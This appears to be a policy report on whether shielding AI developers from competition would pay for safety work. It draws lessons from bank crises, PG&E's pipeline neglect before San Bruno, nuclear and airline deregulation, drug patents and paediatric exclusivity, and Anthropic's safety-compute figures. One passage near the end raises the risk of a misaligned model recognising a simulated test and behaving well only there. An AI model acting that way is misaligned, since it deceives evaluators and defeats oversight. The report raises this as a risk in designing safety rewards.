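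Bank failures hurt outsiders too. Hellmann and colleagues put the losses from the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s at $180 billion, or 3.2 percent of national income, and cite crises elsewhere that cost up to 40 percent. But a bank's risky lending usually threatens the bank itself, so the bank has some reason to limit it. Some AI risks don't threaten any particular developer's licence. If systems from several companies interacted dangerously, each company could blame the others, so franchise value would give them little reason to pay for research on the problem.

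Ending protection can also create danger. The savings and loan crisis followed the removal of limits on deposit rates. Before the East Asian financial crisis of 1997, governments had let in foreign banks and allowed banks to do riskier kinds of business without strengthening supervision to match. In Thailand, the central bank lost many of its most talented staff to better-paid private jobs. A government that licensed only a few AI developers and later opened the market would similarly make the old licences less valuable just as new firms arrived, so it would need to strengthen supervision before opening the market.

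## Utilities, airlines and what spare profit pays for

A valuable licence gives a firm something to lose and also brings in money every year. The simplest argument for protecting AI developers from competition is that they would spend some of this money on safety. Gas and electricity companies are a good test of this, because many of them have no competitors and a regulator sets their prices high enough to cover their costs. Airlines are another, because the US government shielded them from competition for decades and then stopped in 1978.

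### How regulation pays for safety work

Under *cost-of-service regulation*, a regulator works out what it costs to run a utility and sets prices to cover that, plus a return on the money invested in pipes, power stations and other equipment. Leaving out taxes, the utility may collect

revenue = operating costs + depreciation + *s* × *K*,

where *K* is the value of its equipment, called the *rate base*, and *s* is the rate of return the regulator allows.

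In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out that this formula encourages utilities to use too much capital. If investors would accept a return of *r*, the utility's profit beyond that is (*s* − *r*) × *K*. Operating costs don't affect this profit, because customers repay them dollar for dollar. As long as *s* is higher than *r*, the utility earns more by owning more equipment. Regulators can limit this by refusing to count wasteful equipment, and tests of the theory on American utilities gave mixed results. The formula also gives a utility little reason to run its existing equipment well. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) notes that profit under this system depends on "prudently invested" capital and not on the efficiency of current operations.

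Under a *price cap*, the regulator instead sets a maximum price for several years. Britain introduced one for its newly privatised telephone company in 1984, letting prices rise by inflation minus a few percentage points for expected efficiency gains. The firm keeps whatever it saves until the next review, so it profits from cutting waste, but also from cutting safety work if the effects won't be noticed for a few years.

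Suppose a gas company has an ageing pipeline. It can replace the pipe for $100 million or inspect it every year for $8 million. Either would reduce its expected accident losses by $5 million a year. The regulator allows a 10 percent return, investors require 8 percent, and a new pipe lasts 40 years. In the first year, the new pipe costs the company $8 million in returns to investors and $2.5 million in depreciation.

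| First-year effect on the company ($ million) | Replace the pipe | Inspect the pipe |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the work | −10.5 | −8 |
| Accident losses avoided | +5 | +5 |
| **Net effect under a price cap** | **−5.5** | **−3** |
| Extra revenue under cost-of-service regulation | +12.5 | +8 |
| **Net effect under cost-of-service regulation** | **+7** | **+5** |

When its costs are covered, the company replaces the pipe, although inspecting it would be cheaper and equally safe. Under the price cap, it neither replaces nor inspects the pipe, even if the expected damage to neighbours from an explosion is far more than $8 million a year.

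In practice, cost-of-service regulation can work like a price cap for years at a time, because regulators usually set prices from a forecast and leave them alone until the next review. Once the price includes $8 million a year for inspections, a company that cancels them keeps the $8 million and loses only $5 million.

A licensed AI developer would be more like the utility under the price cap. None of the licensing proposals discussed so far would tie a developer's prices to its costs, so the developer would pay for each safety test out of its own profits, however large those were.

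### The money PG&E had for its pipelines

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) has an exclusive franchise to supply gas in much of northern California, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates its prices. On 9 September 2010, one of its pipelines burst under San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, and the fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. PG&E had installed that section of pipe in 1956. In *Presiding Officer's Decision*, Wetzell (2014) found that the company had committed 32 violations in building it and in running its pipeline network over the following decades.

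A shortage of money doesn't explain the neglect. CPUC president Picker (2015) wrote in his penalty decision that PG&E had put off some necessary pipeline work even though the commission had let it charge customers for gas safety investments.

Figures that the CPUC (2011) compiled for Jackie Speier, a member of Congress, show this happening in the company's pipeline replacement programme. Between 1987 and 1999, the commission authorised $1,176 million and PG&E spent $993 million, or 16 percent less. The whole shortfall had built up by 1995, when PG&E spent $43 million of an authorised $108 million. These numbers are approximate, because PG&E itself worked out afterwards how much of each general budget had been meant for the programme.

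An audit of the years just before the explosion, done by Overland Consulting for the commission's staff, found that PG&E's gas transmission and storage business took in $430 million more over twelve years than it needed to earn its authorised return, an average of $36 million a year (quoted in Division of Ratepayer Advocates, *DRA Report on the Pipeline Safety Enhancement Plan*, 2012). The auditors concluded that PG&E could have used some of this surplus to improve gas safety but used it for "general corporate purposes" instead. A second Overland audit found that PG&E had not used $50 million meant for its gas network between 1999 and 2010, according to Insurance Journal (2013). PG&E disputed some of those findings and said it had recently spent more than it received from customers.

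The consultancy Brattle, which also gave evidence in the case, reached the opposite conclusion about the transmission business. Brattle's *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures* found that spending had equalled or exceeded the authorised amounts. Part of the disagreement was over how much the commission had authorised. The auditors put authorised capital spending at $1.73 billion, and an opposing expert put it at $1.35 billion.

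Even if Brattle is right, PG&E could have spent every authorised dollar and still had a surplus, because its revenue could have been higher than forecast. The surplus is the better test of what spare profit pays for, and the auditors' account of it is discouraging. The test is imperfect, though, because the surplus may not have been purely a windfall. The commission's safety staff argued that PG&E's cuts to safety work had helped create it.

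The regulator had also failed to notice the problem. An independent panel blamed PG&E's management, but it found that the commission lacked the resources to monitor how the company looked after its pipelines (CPUC 2011). Without good monitoring, the commission could approve money for safety and have little idea what the company did with it.

### Who paid after the explosion

The Consumer Federation of California's *PG&E customers get bill for gas rebuild* reports that the commission made customers pay about 65 percent of a $1.8 billion pipeline upgrade and dropped a proposal to slash the profit PG&E could earn on it. So Averch and Johnson's formula still applied to much of the work, and PG&E could earn a return on replacing pipes it had neglected.

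The later penalty was tougher. On 9 April 2015 the commissioners voted unanimously to penalise PG&E for nearly 2,500 violations, as Courthouse News reports. Picker's decision set out a total of $1.6 billion, all at the shareholders' expense:

| Part of the penalty | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pipeline safety improvements | $850 million |
| Refund to gas customers | $400 million |
| Fine paid to the state | $300 million |
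| Other safety measures | About $50 million |

PG&E could not add most of the $850 million to its rate base, so it would earn no profit on that work. Two administrative law judges had wanted a $950 million fine and no such fund, but Picker preferred to spend more of the money on the pipelines.

The commission's safety director had gone further. In *Reply Brief of the Consumer Protection and Safety Division*, Hagan (2013) asked for a $2.25 billion penalty, all of it to be spent on safety work. He estimated that making the gas system safe would cost $3 billion to $4 billion, but he feared that a penalty above $2.25 billion would weaken PG&E's finances enough to endanger the public. This is the best argument in the case for letting a protected firm keep some spare profit, because a bankrupt firm can't pay for repairs to a system the public depends on.

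### When utilities lost their protection

In the 1990s many American states began to open electricity generation to competition, a reform known as *restructuring*. Utilities that had been able to charge customers for nearly all their reasonable costs could no longer be sure of doing so.

*Powering Progress* (Sanyal and Cohen, 2009) found that utilities made their large cuts to research and development very early in restructuring, or even when they merely expected it. Spending recovered somewhat once the new rules became clear. That study covered 1990 to 2000. An earlier paper by the same economists, *Deregulation, Restructuring and Changing R&D Paradigms in the US Electric Utility Industry* (Cohen and Sanyal, 2005), covered every major investor-owned utility from 1989 to 1997 and used the differences in how fast states were moving.

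This partly supports the optimists. Guaranteed cost recovery had been paying for research, some of which utilities shared through an industry institute. As with the 19th-century banks, firms reacted before any new competitor arrived. But the partial rebound in research spending suggests that uncertainty about the rules explains some of the cuts. Some of the lost research may also have been worth little, since a utility that can pass its research costs on to customers has no strong reason to stop a failing project.

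The effects also reached the utilities' equipment suppliers. Sanyal and Ghosh (2013), in *Product Market Competition and Upstream Innovation*, used patents to measure these suppliers' innovation and estimated that competition among their customers reduced it by a net 18.3 percent. That figure combines the direct effect of competition with the extra effort firms make to escape it, but excludes changes in how much of an invention's value the supplier could keep, which they estimated separately. They also found that the suppliers' patents became narrower and lower in quality, which they attribute to pressure to bring out inventions faster.

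Christophe Defeuilley and André Furtado found a similar shift in Britain and the United States, where utilities did less research after the reforms and concentrated on projects that would soon give them an advantage. If AI developers behaved the same way, more competition would hurt long-term research on catastrophic risks more than work on a chatbot's everyday mistakes.

### Safer reactors under competitive owners

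Safety at nuclear plants changed in the opposite direction. Starting in the late 1990s, utilities sold almost half of America's 103 nuclear reactors to independent companies whose revenue depended on the market price of electricity. Some policymakers feared the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same period at the ones that weren't. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, removes the effect of anything that affected all reactors alike, such as new federal rules. Hausman found that safety improved after the sales. In her summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), she writes more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved.

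The reactors also ran more of the time. Davis and Wolfram's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) found that operating performance rose by 10 percent, mainly because outages became shorter. Their data followed individual reactors over 40 years, according to NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (2011). An improvement that large suggests that secure income had let the old owners tolerate a lot of idle capacity.

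Both results make sense if a safety problem shuts the plant. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour loses $960,000 in sales each day it is closed, so a 30-day shutdown costs about $29 million. A price-regulated utility could often charge its customers for replacement power, while an independent owner had to absorb the loss. Hausman therefore argues that plant managers had an interest in avoiding safety incidents.

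But competition may not be the only cause of the improvement. A few companies that already ran reactors took over many of the others, and Davis and Wolfram report that the three largest came to control a third of American nuclear capacity. These companies may have been better at running reactors. If so, the evidence partly supports having fewer, more experienced firms, as long as they still have to earn their money in a market. Nuclear operators also inspect one another and share liability for accidents, which gives them reasons to be careful that companies in most industries lack.

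No American reactor melted down in this period, so the studies cover only less serious problems. An owner that avoids frequent small failures won't necessarily pay to prevent a disaster that might happen once in ten thousand years. Hausman also warns that some of the ageing plants may struggle to stay profitable, and an owner that expects to close a plant soon has less reason to maintain it.

Together, the electricity studies fit the distinction between private and public safety. Market competition rewarded owners for keeping their own plants running but not for research whose results would help everyone, and spending on that research fell.

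### Airline profits and accidents

Until 1978, a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled U.S. airlines' fares and routes. After Congress ended most of these controls, critics worried that price competition would make flying more dangerous. In *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, McKenzie quotes one critic, the attorney Paul Stephen Dempsey, who wrote in 1990 that deregulation had harmed safety.

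Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether less profitable airlines have more accidents. She followed 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986, comparing each one's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) in one year with its accidents in the next. She allowed for differences in flight length, the airline's experience and the dangers of flying in Alaska or abroad.

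An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had about 7.4 percent fewer accidents the following year. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise enough that chance could explain it. But the link became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average over time, so it is unlikely to exist only because some airlines had managers who were better at both profit and safety.

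The effect was mostly at smaller airlines, where the same increase in margin went with roughly 15 to 20 percent fewer accidents. Rose found no clear effect at the largest airlines. The contrast was sharper in reports of *incidents*, dangerous events that do not end in serious injury or damage. Each additional percentage point of margin went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents at small airlines and about 2 to 3 percent fewer at medium-sized ones, but more reported incidents at large ones. Incident reports are less reliable than accident records because a careful airline may report more of its problems.

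Rose offers several explanations but can't tell from her data which are right. Smaller airlines may find it harder to borrow for maintenance and training, or may take more risks when close to bankruptcy. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the safety regulator, may also monitor the largest airlines more closely, making it harder for them to skimp on precautions.

Later evidence is mixed. Rose reports that Evans's study of 105 airlines from 1970 to 1987 produced almost the same estimate, with less precision. But it used profits from the same year as the accidents, so some of the link could come from accidents reducing profits. Peter Madsen's study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found a different pattern, according to BYU, his university. Airlines were safest when their profits were either far above or far below their target. For every 10 percent that profits differed from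 the target in either direction, an accident became 7 percent less likely. Madsen's explanation is that managers who are close to a target may trim safety spending to reach it, perhaps without realising.

If Madsen is right, higher profits might improve safety only until investors come to expect them. A protected licence would at first give an AI developer more profit than expected. Once investors had raised their forecasts, the developer's managers would again be close to a profit target and might again be tempted to save on testing.

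### The accident record after deregulation

Rose found no increase in accident risk after 1978, and in one version of her analysis the accident rate fell by about 7 percent a year from 1957 to 1986. Flying kept getting safer in the following decades, although competition drove several large airlines into bankruptcy.

This is compatible with a real link between profit and safety. Rose's main estimate implies that if deregulation had cut every airline's margin by 5 percentage points, accidents would have risen by about 5 percent. Less than a year of ordinary safety progress would have offset that rise, so deregulation might have slowed the improvement without a noticeable effect on total accidents. This is hard to check because Congress deregulated the whole industry at once and left no protected group of airlines for comparison.

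Congress had stopped protecting airlines' profits and removed most of their protection from competition, but airlines still needed a demanding safety licence from the FAA. Their record is the strongest evidence in this group of cases that a developer permit could work without a cap on the number of firms. The comparison with AI has limits, since investigators can usually establish why an aircraft crashed, and aviation regulators had decades of such investigations to learn from.

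### Turning secure income into safety spending

A shortage of cash could explain Rose's results for small airlines. It might also hold back safety work at an AI start-up that is running out of money, but probably not at a developer that can raise billions from investors.

When a company has enough cash, a regulator can require it to spend money on the intended work or return it. California used such a rule for another utility, Southern California Edison, according to the Division of Ratepayer Advocates. The company had to return to customers any money it had received for reliability projects and not spent, but it could not charge them more if it overspent. Under this rule, the company in the earlier pipeline example would not gain by cancelling its inspections, because it would have to give back the $8 million and would still face the extra $5 million in expected accident losses.

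Such a rule ensures that the firm spends the money, but the firm could still waste it by paying $8 million for careless inspections. Protected firms can accumulate such costs without getting safer. NBC Bay Area reports that the panel that investigated San Bruno found too many layers of management at PG&E and uneven expertise among its managers. After the explosion, PG&E invested in safety and reorganised, but the CPUC later proposed another investigation because accidents kept happening.

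A cap on AI licences would raise developers' profits without earmarking any of the money, whereas PG&E's regulators at least tried to tie revenue to safety work. Unless the licence required specific safety work and someone competent checked its quality, a well-funded developer would have little financial reason to choose that work over dividends, higher salaries or more computing power for its next model.

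## Drug companies and the research that protected profits buy

PG&E's record concerns what a protected firm does with secure income in general. The drug industry offers better evidence on research, because governments protect drug companies' profits to fund research. Economists have studied both whether higher profits lead drug companies to do more research and what kinds of research they lead to. The second question matters more for AI safety, because a licence could double a developer's research budget without adding anything to the study of catastrophic risks.

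Drug companies get two kinds of protection. A *patent* lets an inventor stop others from selling an invention, generally for 20 years from filing. Drug companies usually file when they discover a molecule, and approval takes about ten more years, so they may have only half the term left when sales begin. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, also grants *regulatory exclusivity*, which lasts five years for a new chemical and seven for a drug that treats a rare disease. When the protection runs out, other companies sell cheap copies, called generics. Unlike a cap on AI licences, neither protection stops a rival from developing a different drug for the same disease.

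### Bigger markets and more drugs

A good drug creates its own market, which makes it hard to measure how profits affect research. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using changes in market size caused by the ageing of the baby boomers. They worked out how much people of each age used each type of drug, held those habits fixed and calculated how demographic change alone would have altered each market. As the boomers grew older, fewer new drugs appeared for conditions of the young and more for those of the middle-aged.

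A market with 1 percent more potential sales gained about 4 percent in actual sales and about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in line with actual sales. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues found a much weaker effect in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (2015). In their preferred estimate, a market 10 percent larger attracts 2.3 percent more new drugs, or one for every $2.5 billion in extra revenue.

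Higher profits lead to more research, though perhaps at a high price. But these markets grew because they had more patients, whereas a licence would raise profits by shutting out competitors. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, the company with the best drug does no research to improve it because of Arrow's replacement effect, and challengers do all the research, hoping to take its place. A cap on AI licences would keep out some challengers.

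### What companies did with a windfall

In 2003 Congress expanded Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, to cover drugs that patients take at home. The new benefit, called Part D, began in 2006. Companies that already sold drugs to older people could expect a windfall.

Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2022), in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, used Part D to test what companies do with extra money. Suppose two otherwise similar companies each sell one drug mainly to older people and another to a younger group, and each has one patent that is about to expire. The company whose patent on the older people's drug lasts longer gains more from Part D. They compared about 270 companies in this way and found that an increase of one standard deviation in exposure to Part D led a company to start developing 11 percent more drugs.

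Nearly all the increase came from drugs whose chemical structure differed from anything companies had tried before. When a company's research spending rose 10 percent, it developed 10 to 16 percent more novel drugs but at most 3 percent more "me-too" drugs, which closely resemble existing ones. The new drugs were for patients of all ages, so the companies weren't simply responding to the bigger market among the elderly.

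Krieger and colleagues think the companies had been avoiding risk. Novel drugs were less likely to win approval, but their patents were worth more on average. A company that fears running short of cash may decide against developing a novel drug even though it would pay off on average, and a windfall makes developing one safer for the company.

This is the best evidence in the report so far that spare profit leads to more ambitious research, but it has two limits as a guide to AI safety. First, companies that already had large cash reserves did not respond to the windfall, and the leading AI developers can raise billions. Second, novel drugs were good investments for the companies, whereas research on public safety usually is not.

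*Expected Profits and The Scientific Novelty of Innovation* (Dranove, Garthwaite and Hermosilla, 2020) studied the same reform and found nearly the opposite. It classified drugs by how often companies had already tested the same biological approach. It estimated that between 2012 and 2018, Part D raised the number of trials by 106 percent for the most familiar approaches and by only 14 percent for approaches new to medicine. Some of the extra trials combined known approaches in new ways, which can still help patients. An earlier paper by the same economists, *Pharmaceutical Profits and the Social Value of Innovation* (2014), found that most of the additional biotechnology products were for diseases that already had several treatments.

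Both findings could be right. As a review quoted by Healthcare Economist (2025) points out, Krieger and colleagues used the immediate effect of Part D on companies' finances, while Dranove and colleagues looked at the larger market for future drugs. Money from existing drugs made it safer for companies to take risks, while the larger market made familiar products more lucrative, and those were quicker to develop. The two teams also defined novelty differently, but that probably isn't the main reason they disagree, because Krieger and colleagues found more drugs with new biological targets too.

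A licence that protected AI developers' profits would give them money to spend on research, but it would also steer that research towards what their customers already buy by raising the reward for it. Basic science may not benefit at all. *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, 2021) found that the larger drug market had no effect on biomedical research in the decade after Medicare Part D began.

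### Why companies prefer trials that finish quickly

Patents also steer research towards projects with an early payoff. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research*, studied this in cancer, where a company usually has to show that its drug helps patients live longer. A trial in advanced cancer can finish quickly because most of the patients die within a few years. A private company funded a three-year trial in patients whose prostate cancer had spread, while the government's National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial in patients whose prostate cancer had not.

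Suppose a company patents a drug on the day its trial begins and would earn $500 million a year from sales. After a three-year trial it has 17 years of protection left, worth $8.5 billion before discounting. After an 18-year trial it has two years left, worth $1 billion. If the government doubled the yearly profit, the short project would gain $8.5 billion and the long one only $1 billion. A project that took more than 20 years would gain nothing.

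The pattern of trials from 1973 to 2011 fits this incentive:

| Type of cancer research | Five-year survival | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that has spread to distant organs | About 10% | Nearly 12,000 |
| Cancer that has not spread | About 70% | Just over 6,000 |
| Prevention | Not applicable | Fewer than 500 |

Early cancers might get fewer trials because they are harder to study, or because patients care less about new treatments for them. To check, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and other blood cancers, where the FDA often accepts a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that stands in for survival. Doctors can count a patient's blood cells within months instead of waiting years to see who lives. Blood cancers had about twice as many trials as other cancers with similar survival rates, and their trials did not favour patients expected to die soon. When patients died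 quickly and a surrogate saved little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials, which makes it less likely that blood cancers were just easier to study.

Even a funder that cared only about patients would prefer quick results, so the next test compared public with private trials. Where five-year survival was 10 percentage points higher, there were about 9 percent fewer public trials and 13 percent fewer private ones. Governments had funded essentially all the trials longer than 20 years whose funder was known. Every cancer-prevention drug that companies had developed relied on either a surrogate endpoint or a publicly funded trial.

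The comparison has weaknesses. The funder was unknown for about half the trials, and governments may favour long studies because companies neglect them, which would exaggerate the difference in their preferences. Budish and colleagues also can't tell how much of the effect comes from patents and how much from impatient managers. They estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long trials, but the figure is very uncertain. Part of that loss would remain even if companies valued the future as much as society does.

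### Distant and shared payoffs in alignment

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Some of it resembles a trial of a treatment for advanced cancer, because a developer can tell within weeks whether a new training method makes a chatbot follow instructions better. Research on controlling systems far more capable than today's is closer to a cancer prevention trial. It could take years to show any benefit, and a developer may not know whether it worked until such a system exists.

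Protected profits might help with the delay before research pays off. A licence could last longer than a patent, so a developer could expect to still be in business by then. But this wouldn't help much if the developer expected AI to transform its market within three years. The developer also might not need the result until after its rivals had solved the problem.

A longer licence gives a company no more reason to fund research whose benefits go to others. Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* that novel drug candidates were more likely than incremental ones to inspire successful drugs later. But companies have a reason to prefer incremental candidates, because they are easier to evaluate. A drug company at least owns the patent on a novel molecule, while an AI developer that publishes its safety research usually has no similar protection.

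### Looking for harm in one's own product

Companies have even less reason to do research that might show their own product is dangerous. The best-known example is Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck began selling in 1999. In 2000, Merck published a trial of about 8,000 patients that compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen. Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems, but 0.4 percent of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent on naproxen. Merck said this was because naproxen protected the heart.

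Merck kept selling Vioxx, which brought in about $2.5 billion in 2003. It withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another of its trials found that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo. Merck later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the resulting lawsuits, which was less than two years' sales at the 2003 level.

Merck had designed the second trial to find out whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, which might have given it a new use to sell. So a profitable drug did pay for the study that ended its sales, but Merck also had a commercial reason to run that study. Merck could have afforded a large trial of heart risks in 2000, but it had no financial reason to run one, since a bad result would have put billions in sales at risk.

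Regulators can require such research, but companies often finish it late. Under the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003, the FDA can make companies study certain new drugs in children, and many of these studies take place after the drug is on sale. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) covers the studies required for drugs approved between 2011 and 2023. Of the 222 studies due by the end of 2024, companies had completed 24 percent by the original deadline and 55 percent in total. The FDA had granted more than 700 extensions under this law by 2023. It has few ways to punish a company once a drug is on the market.

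Unfavorable results also took longer to reach doctors. Labels changed an average of 5.7 years after a drug's approval when the studies supported using it in children, and 8.3 years after approval when they found that it was unsafe or didn't work. Companies may have been delaying unwelcome results, but the public records don't give reasons for the delays, and trials of a disappointing drug may take longer to recruit children.

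### Six months of protection for studies in children

Another American programme rewards companies for this knowledge with extra protection from competition. In the 1990s only about a quarter of approved drugs had enough data on children for the FDA to approve instructions for treating them. The FDA encouraged companies in 1994 to do more studies but did not require any, and few did. In 1997 Congress created *paediatric exclusivity*, which keeps generics off the market for six more months if a company completes the studies in children that the FDA requested.

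The FDA sends the company a written request that specifies the disease, the number of studies, how many children to enrol and how to design the trials. If the company completes the studies as specified, it gets the six months whatever the results. The extra protection also covers sales to adults, which usually bring in most of the money. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Kid Tested Government Approved* explains that if the company refuses, it gets no extra protection and the FDA can seek a publicly funded study instead.

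Companies responded with more than 300 studies from 1998 to May 2008, and the FDA changed 148 labels as a result, according to *Recent developments and strategies in pediatric pharmacology research in the USA*. *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations* reports that by August 2010 the FDA had issued 394 requests but granted the extra protection to only 173 drugs. Some of the other studies were probably still under way.

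Li, Eisenstein and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program*, estimated what nine companies spent and earned. The typical (median) set of studies cost $12.3 million before tax, and the typical company came out $134 million ahead after tax. But the results varied enormously, as these five drugs show:

| Condition | Cost of studies after tax | Net gain from six months | What doctors learned |
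|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | $6.9 million | $507.9 million | The drug could treat children aged 1 to 17 |
| Depression and anxiety | $34.7 million | $242.4 million | No proven benefit; a risk of suicidal behaviour |
| Attention deficit disorder | $30.1 million | $69.6 million | Higher doses gave no additional benefit |
| High blood pressure | $10.4 million | $40.9 million | The right doses for smaller children |
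| Bacterial infection | $13.2 million | −$8.9 million | The drug could treat babies over three months old, but not for meningitis |

About two and a half days of extra protection would have covered the cost of the studies for the reflux drug, compared with about 18 months for the infection drug. The reward depends on how much the drug sells to adults, not on what doctors learn from the study about children. Critics called the programme a "windfall to the prescription drug industry", and patients and insurers pay for it because generics arrive later.

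The nine drugs make the programme look more generous than it was. Five of the nine sold more than $1 billion a year, compared with 22 percent of all the drugs that companies submitted from 2002 to 2004. Li and colleagues also left out some costs, such as developing a liquid version for children. They warned that cutting the reward to three months for every drug could discourage studies of drugs with low sales, while the most profitable drugs would still earn far more than their studies cost. Basing the reward on the cost of the studies would avoid this but give companies a reason to inflate their costs.

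The mismatch has persisted. Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues (2024), in *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs*, examined four cancer drugs whose studies cost an average of $39 million per drug. They estimated that the extra six months would bring in an average of $309 million. That average relies partly on projected sales, because two of the drugs are not due to face generics until 2027 and 2028. One of those two, ruxolitinib, could bring in an estimated $741 million in return for two trials that did not lead to its approval for children.

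Rewarding companies even when their trials fail is one of the programme's best features, because a company that earned the six months only when its drug worked would have a reason to avoid studies likely to find harm. Of the 59 drugs submitted from 2002 to 2004, nine gained new warnings or other safety information about children, and 12 turned out not to work in children. Studies that companies had done to earn the extra protection also produced most of the data that led the FDA's advisers to recommend a prominent warning about antidepressants and suicidal behaviour in young patients.

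The timing of the reward probably also matters. A company gets the additional six months only after it finishes the work, whereas a company that owes the FDA a study after approval is already selling its drug. An AI licence could likewise extend a developer's protection only after the developer completes specified safety research.

### What a regulator would ask AI developers to study

Paediatric exclusivity works because the FDA can describe the study it wants. It can ask for a trial in 200 children with high blood pressure, and doctors broadly agree on how to measure whether the drug lowered it. Companies, regulators and university researchers also have decades of experience designing trials, because drugs have to pass them before approval. In alignment research, by contrast, nobody knows how to specify a study that would show that a highly capable AI system will remain safe once it has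 more freedom to act.

Surrogate endpoints are risky for the same reason. Doctors accept blood counts as a surrogate in leukaemia because they have seen that patients whose counts recover tend to live longer. An AI regulator might reward developers whose models behave well in a simulated office, but a misaligned model could recognise the simulation and behave well only there. Developers would then earn extra protection for getting better at passing the test.

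Some questions about AI would suit the FDA's approach better. A regulator could ask a developer to recruit 200 people without scientific training, give half of them access to its newest model and measure whether that half made more progress on a harmless task that requires the same skills as building a biological weapon. The regulator could specify the number of participants and the outcome to be measured in advance, and grant the reward whether or not the model turned out to be dangerous.

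## What AI developers spend on safety

Drug companies have to register their trials, so economists could check what extra profits paid for. AI developers' research budgets are harder to see. The most direct figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety research took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026.

### What the 6 percent counts

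Anthropic published the estimate that September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a few days after Amodei called for a slowdown. It hoped other labs would measure the same things. It included computing power partly because this is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). A count of safety researchers is harder to verify because a company can give almost anyone that title, whereas there is a record of what its chips ran.

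The estimate is deliberately low. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic left out work that makes models both safer and more capable. It also left out the computing power for its safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. If work that improves both safety and capability used another 15 percent of research computing, a developer could justify any figure from 6 to 21 percent.

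News reports disagree about what Anthropic's second figure, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the research that AI systems largely carry out themselves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all research computing used for AI-driven work. IT之家's account is more detailed and probably right. If so, safety made up a larger share of AI-driven research than of other research. For example, if AI-driven research used a quarter of the research computing, only 4 percent of the remainder would have gone to safety.

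A single week is also a small sample. Suppose a lab normally uses 100 units of computing power on research, 10 of them for safety. In a week when it also starts a training run that needs 67 more units, safety's share drops from 10 to 6 percent, even though safety researchers still use 10 units. Anthropic's safety share could have been unusually high or low in the week measured.

The dollar value of the 6 percent depends on how much of a lab's computing budget goes to research. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the labs' spending on computing, puts Anthropic's at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That total includes the computing used to serve customers. If all of it had gone to research, 6 percent would have been about $600 million for the quarter, and if half had, about $300 million. Safety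 researchers' salaries would be extra, as would any revenue Anthropic gave up by delaying a release.

### Share and amount

Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023, and OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year. At Anthropic's rate, a developer could each year halve the share of computing spending that goes to safety and still double its safety spending. If Anthropic had spent half of its 2023 computing budget on safety research, that would have been $217 million for the year, less than the $300 million that a 6 percent share may have amounted to in one quarter of 2026.

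The amount a developer spends on safety matters more than the share of its spending if researchers have a fixed set of problems to solve, because more money helps them finish sooner whatever the company spends on other things. But if each more capable model brings new problems, safety research has to keep up with capability research, and the share is the better guide. A licence that made developers richer could raise the amount without changing the share, so optimists and pessimists could both claim that the result supported them.

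The distinction between the share of a budget spent on safety and the amount spent also matters when comparing developers in different countries. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI spends roughly ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Z.ai or MiniMax. If OpenAI gave 6 percent of its computing budget to safety, either Chinese company would have to give about 60 percent of its own to match the amount.

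### What Anthropic can afford

Anthropic's finances became public on 26 October 2026, when it filed the document that American companies must submit before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the loss came from an accounting rule. As Anthropic's shares rose in value, it had to revalue notes it had issued to investors.

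Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that its cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter, it had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent.

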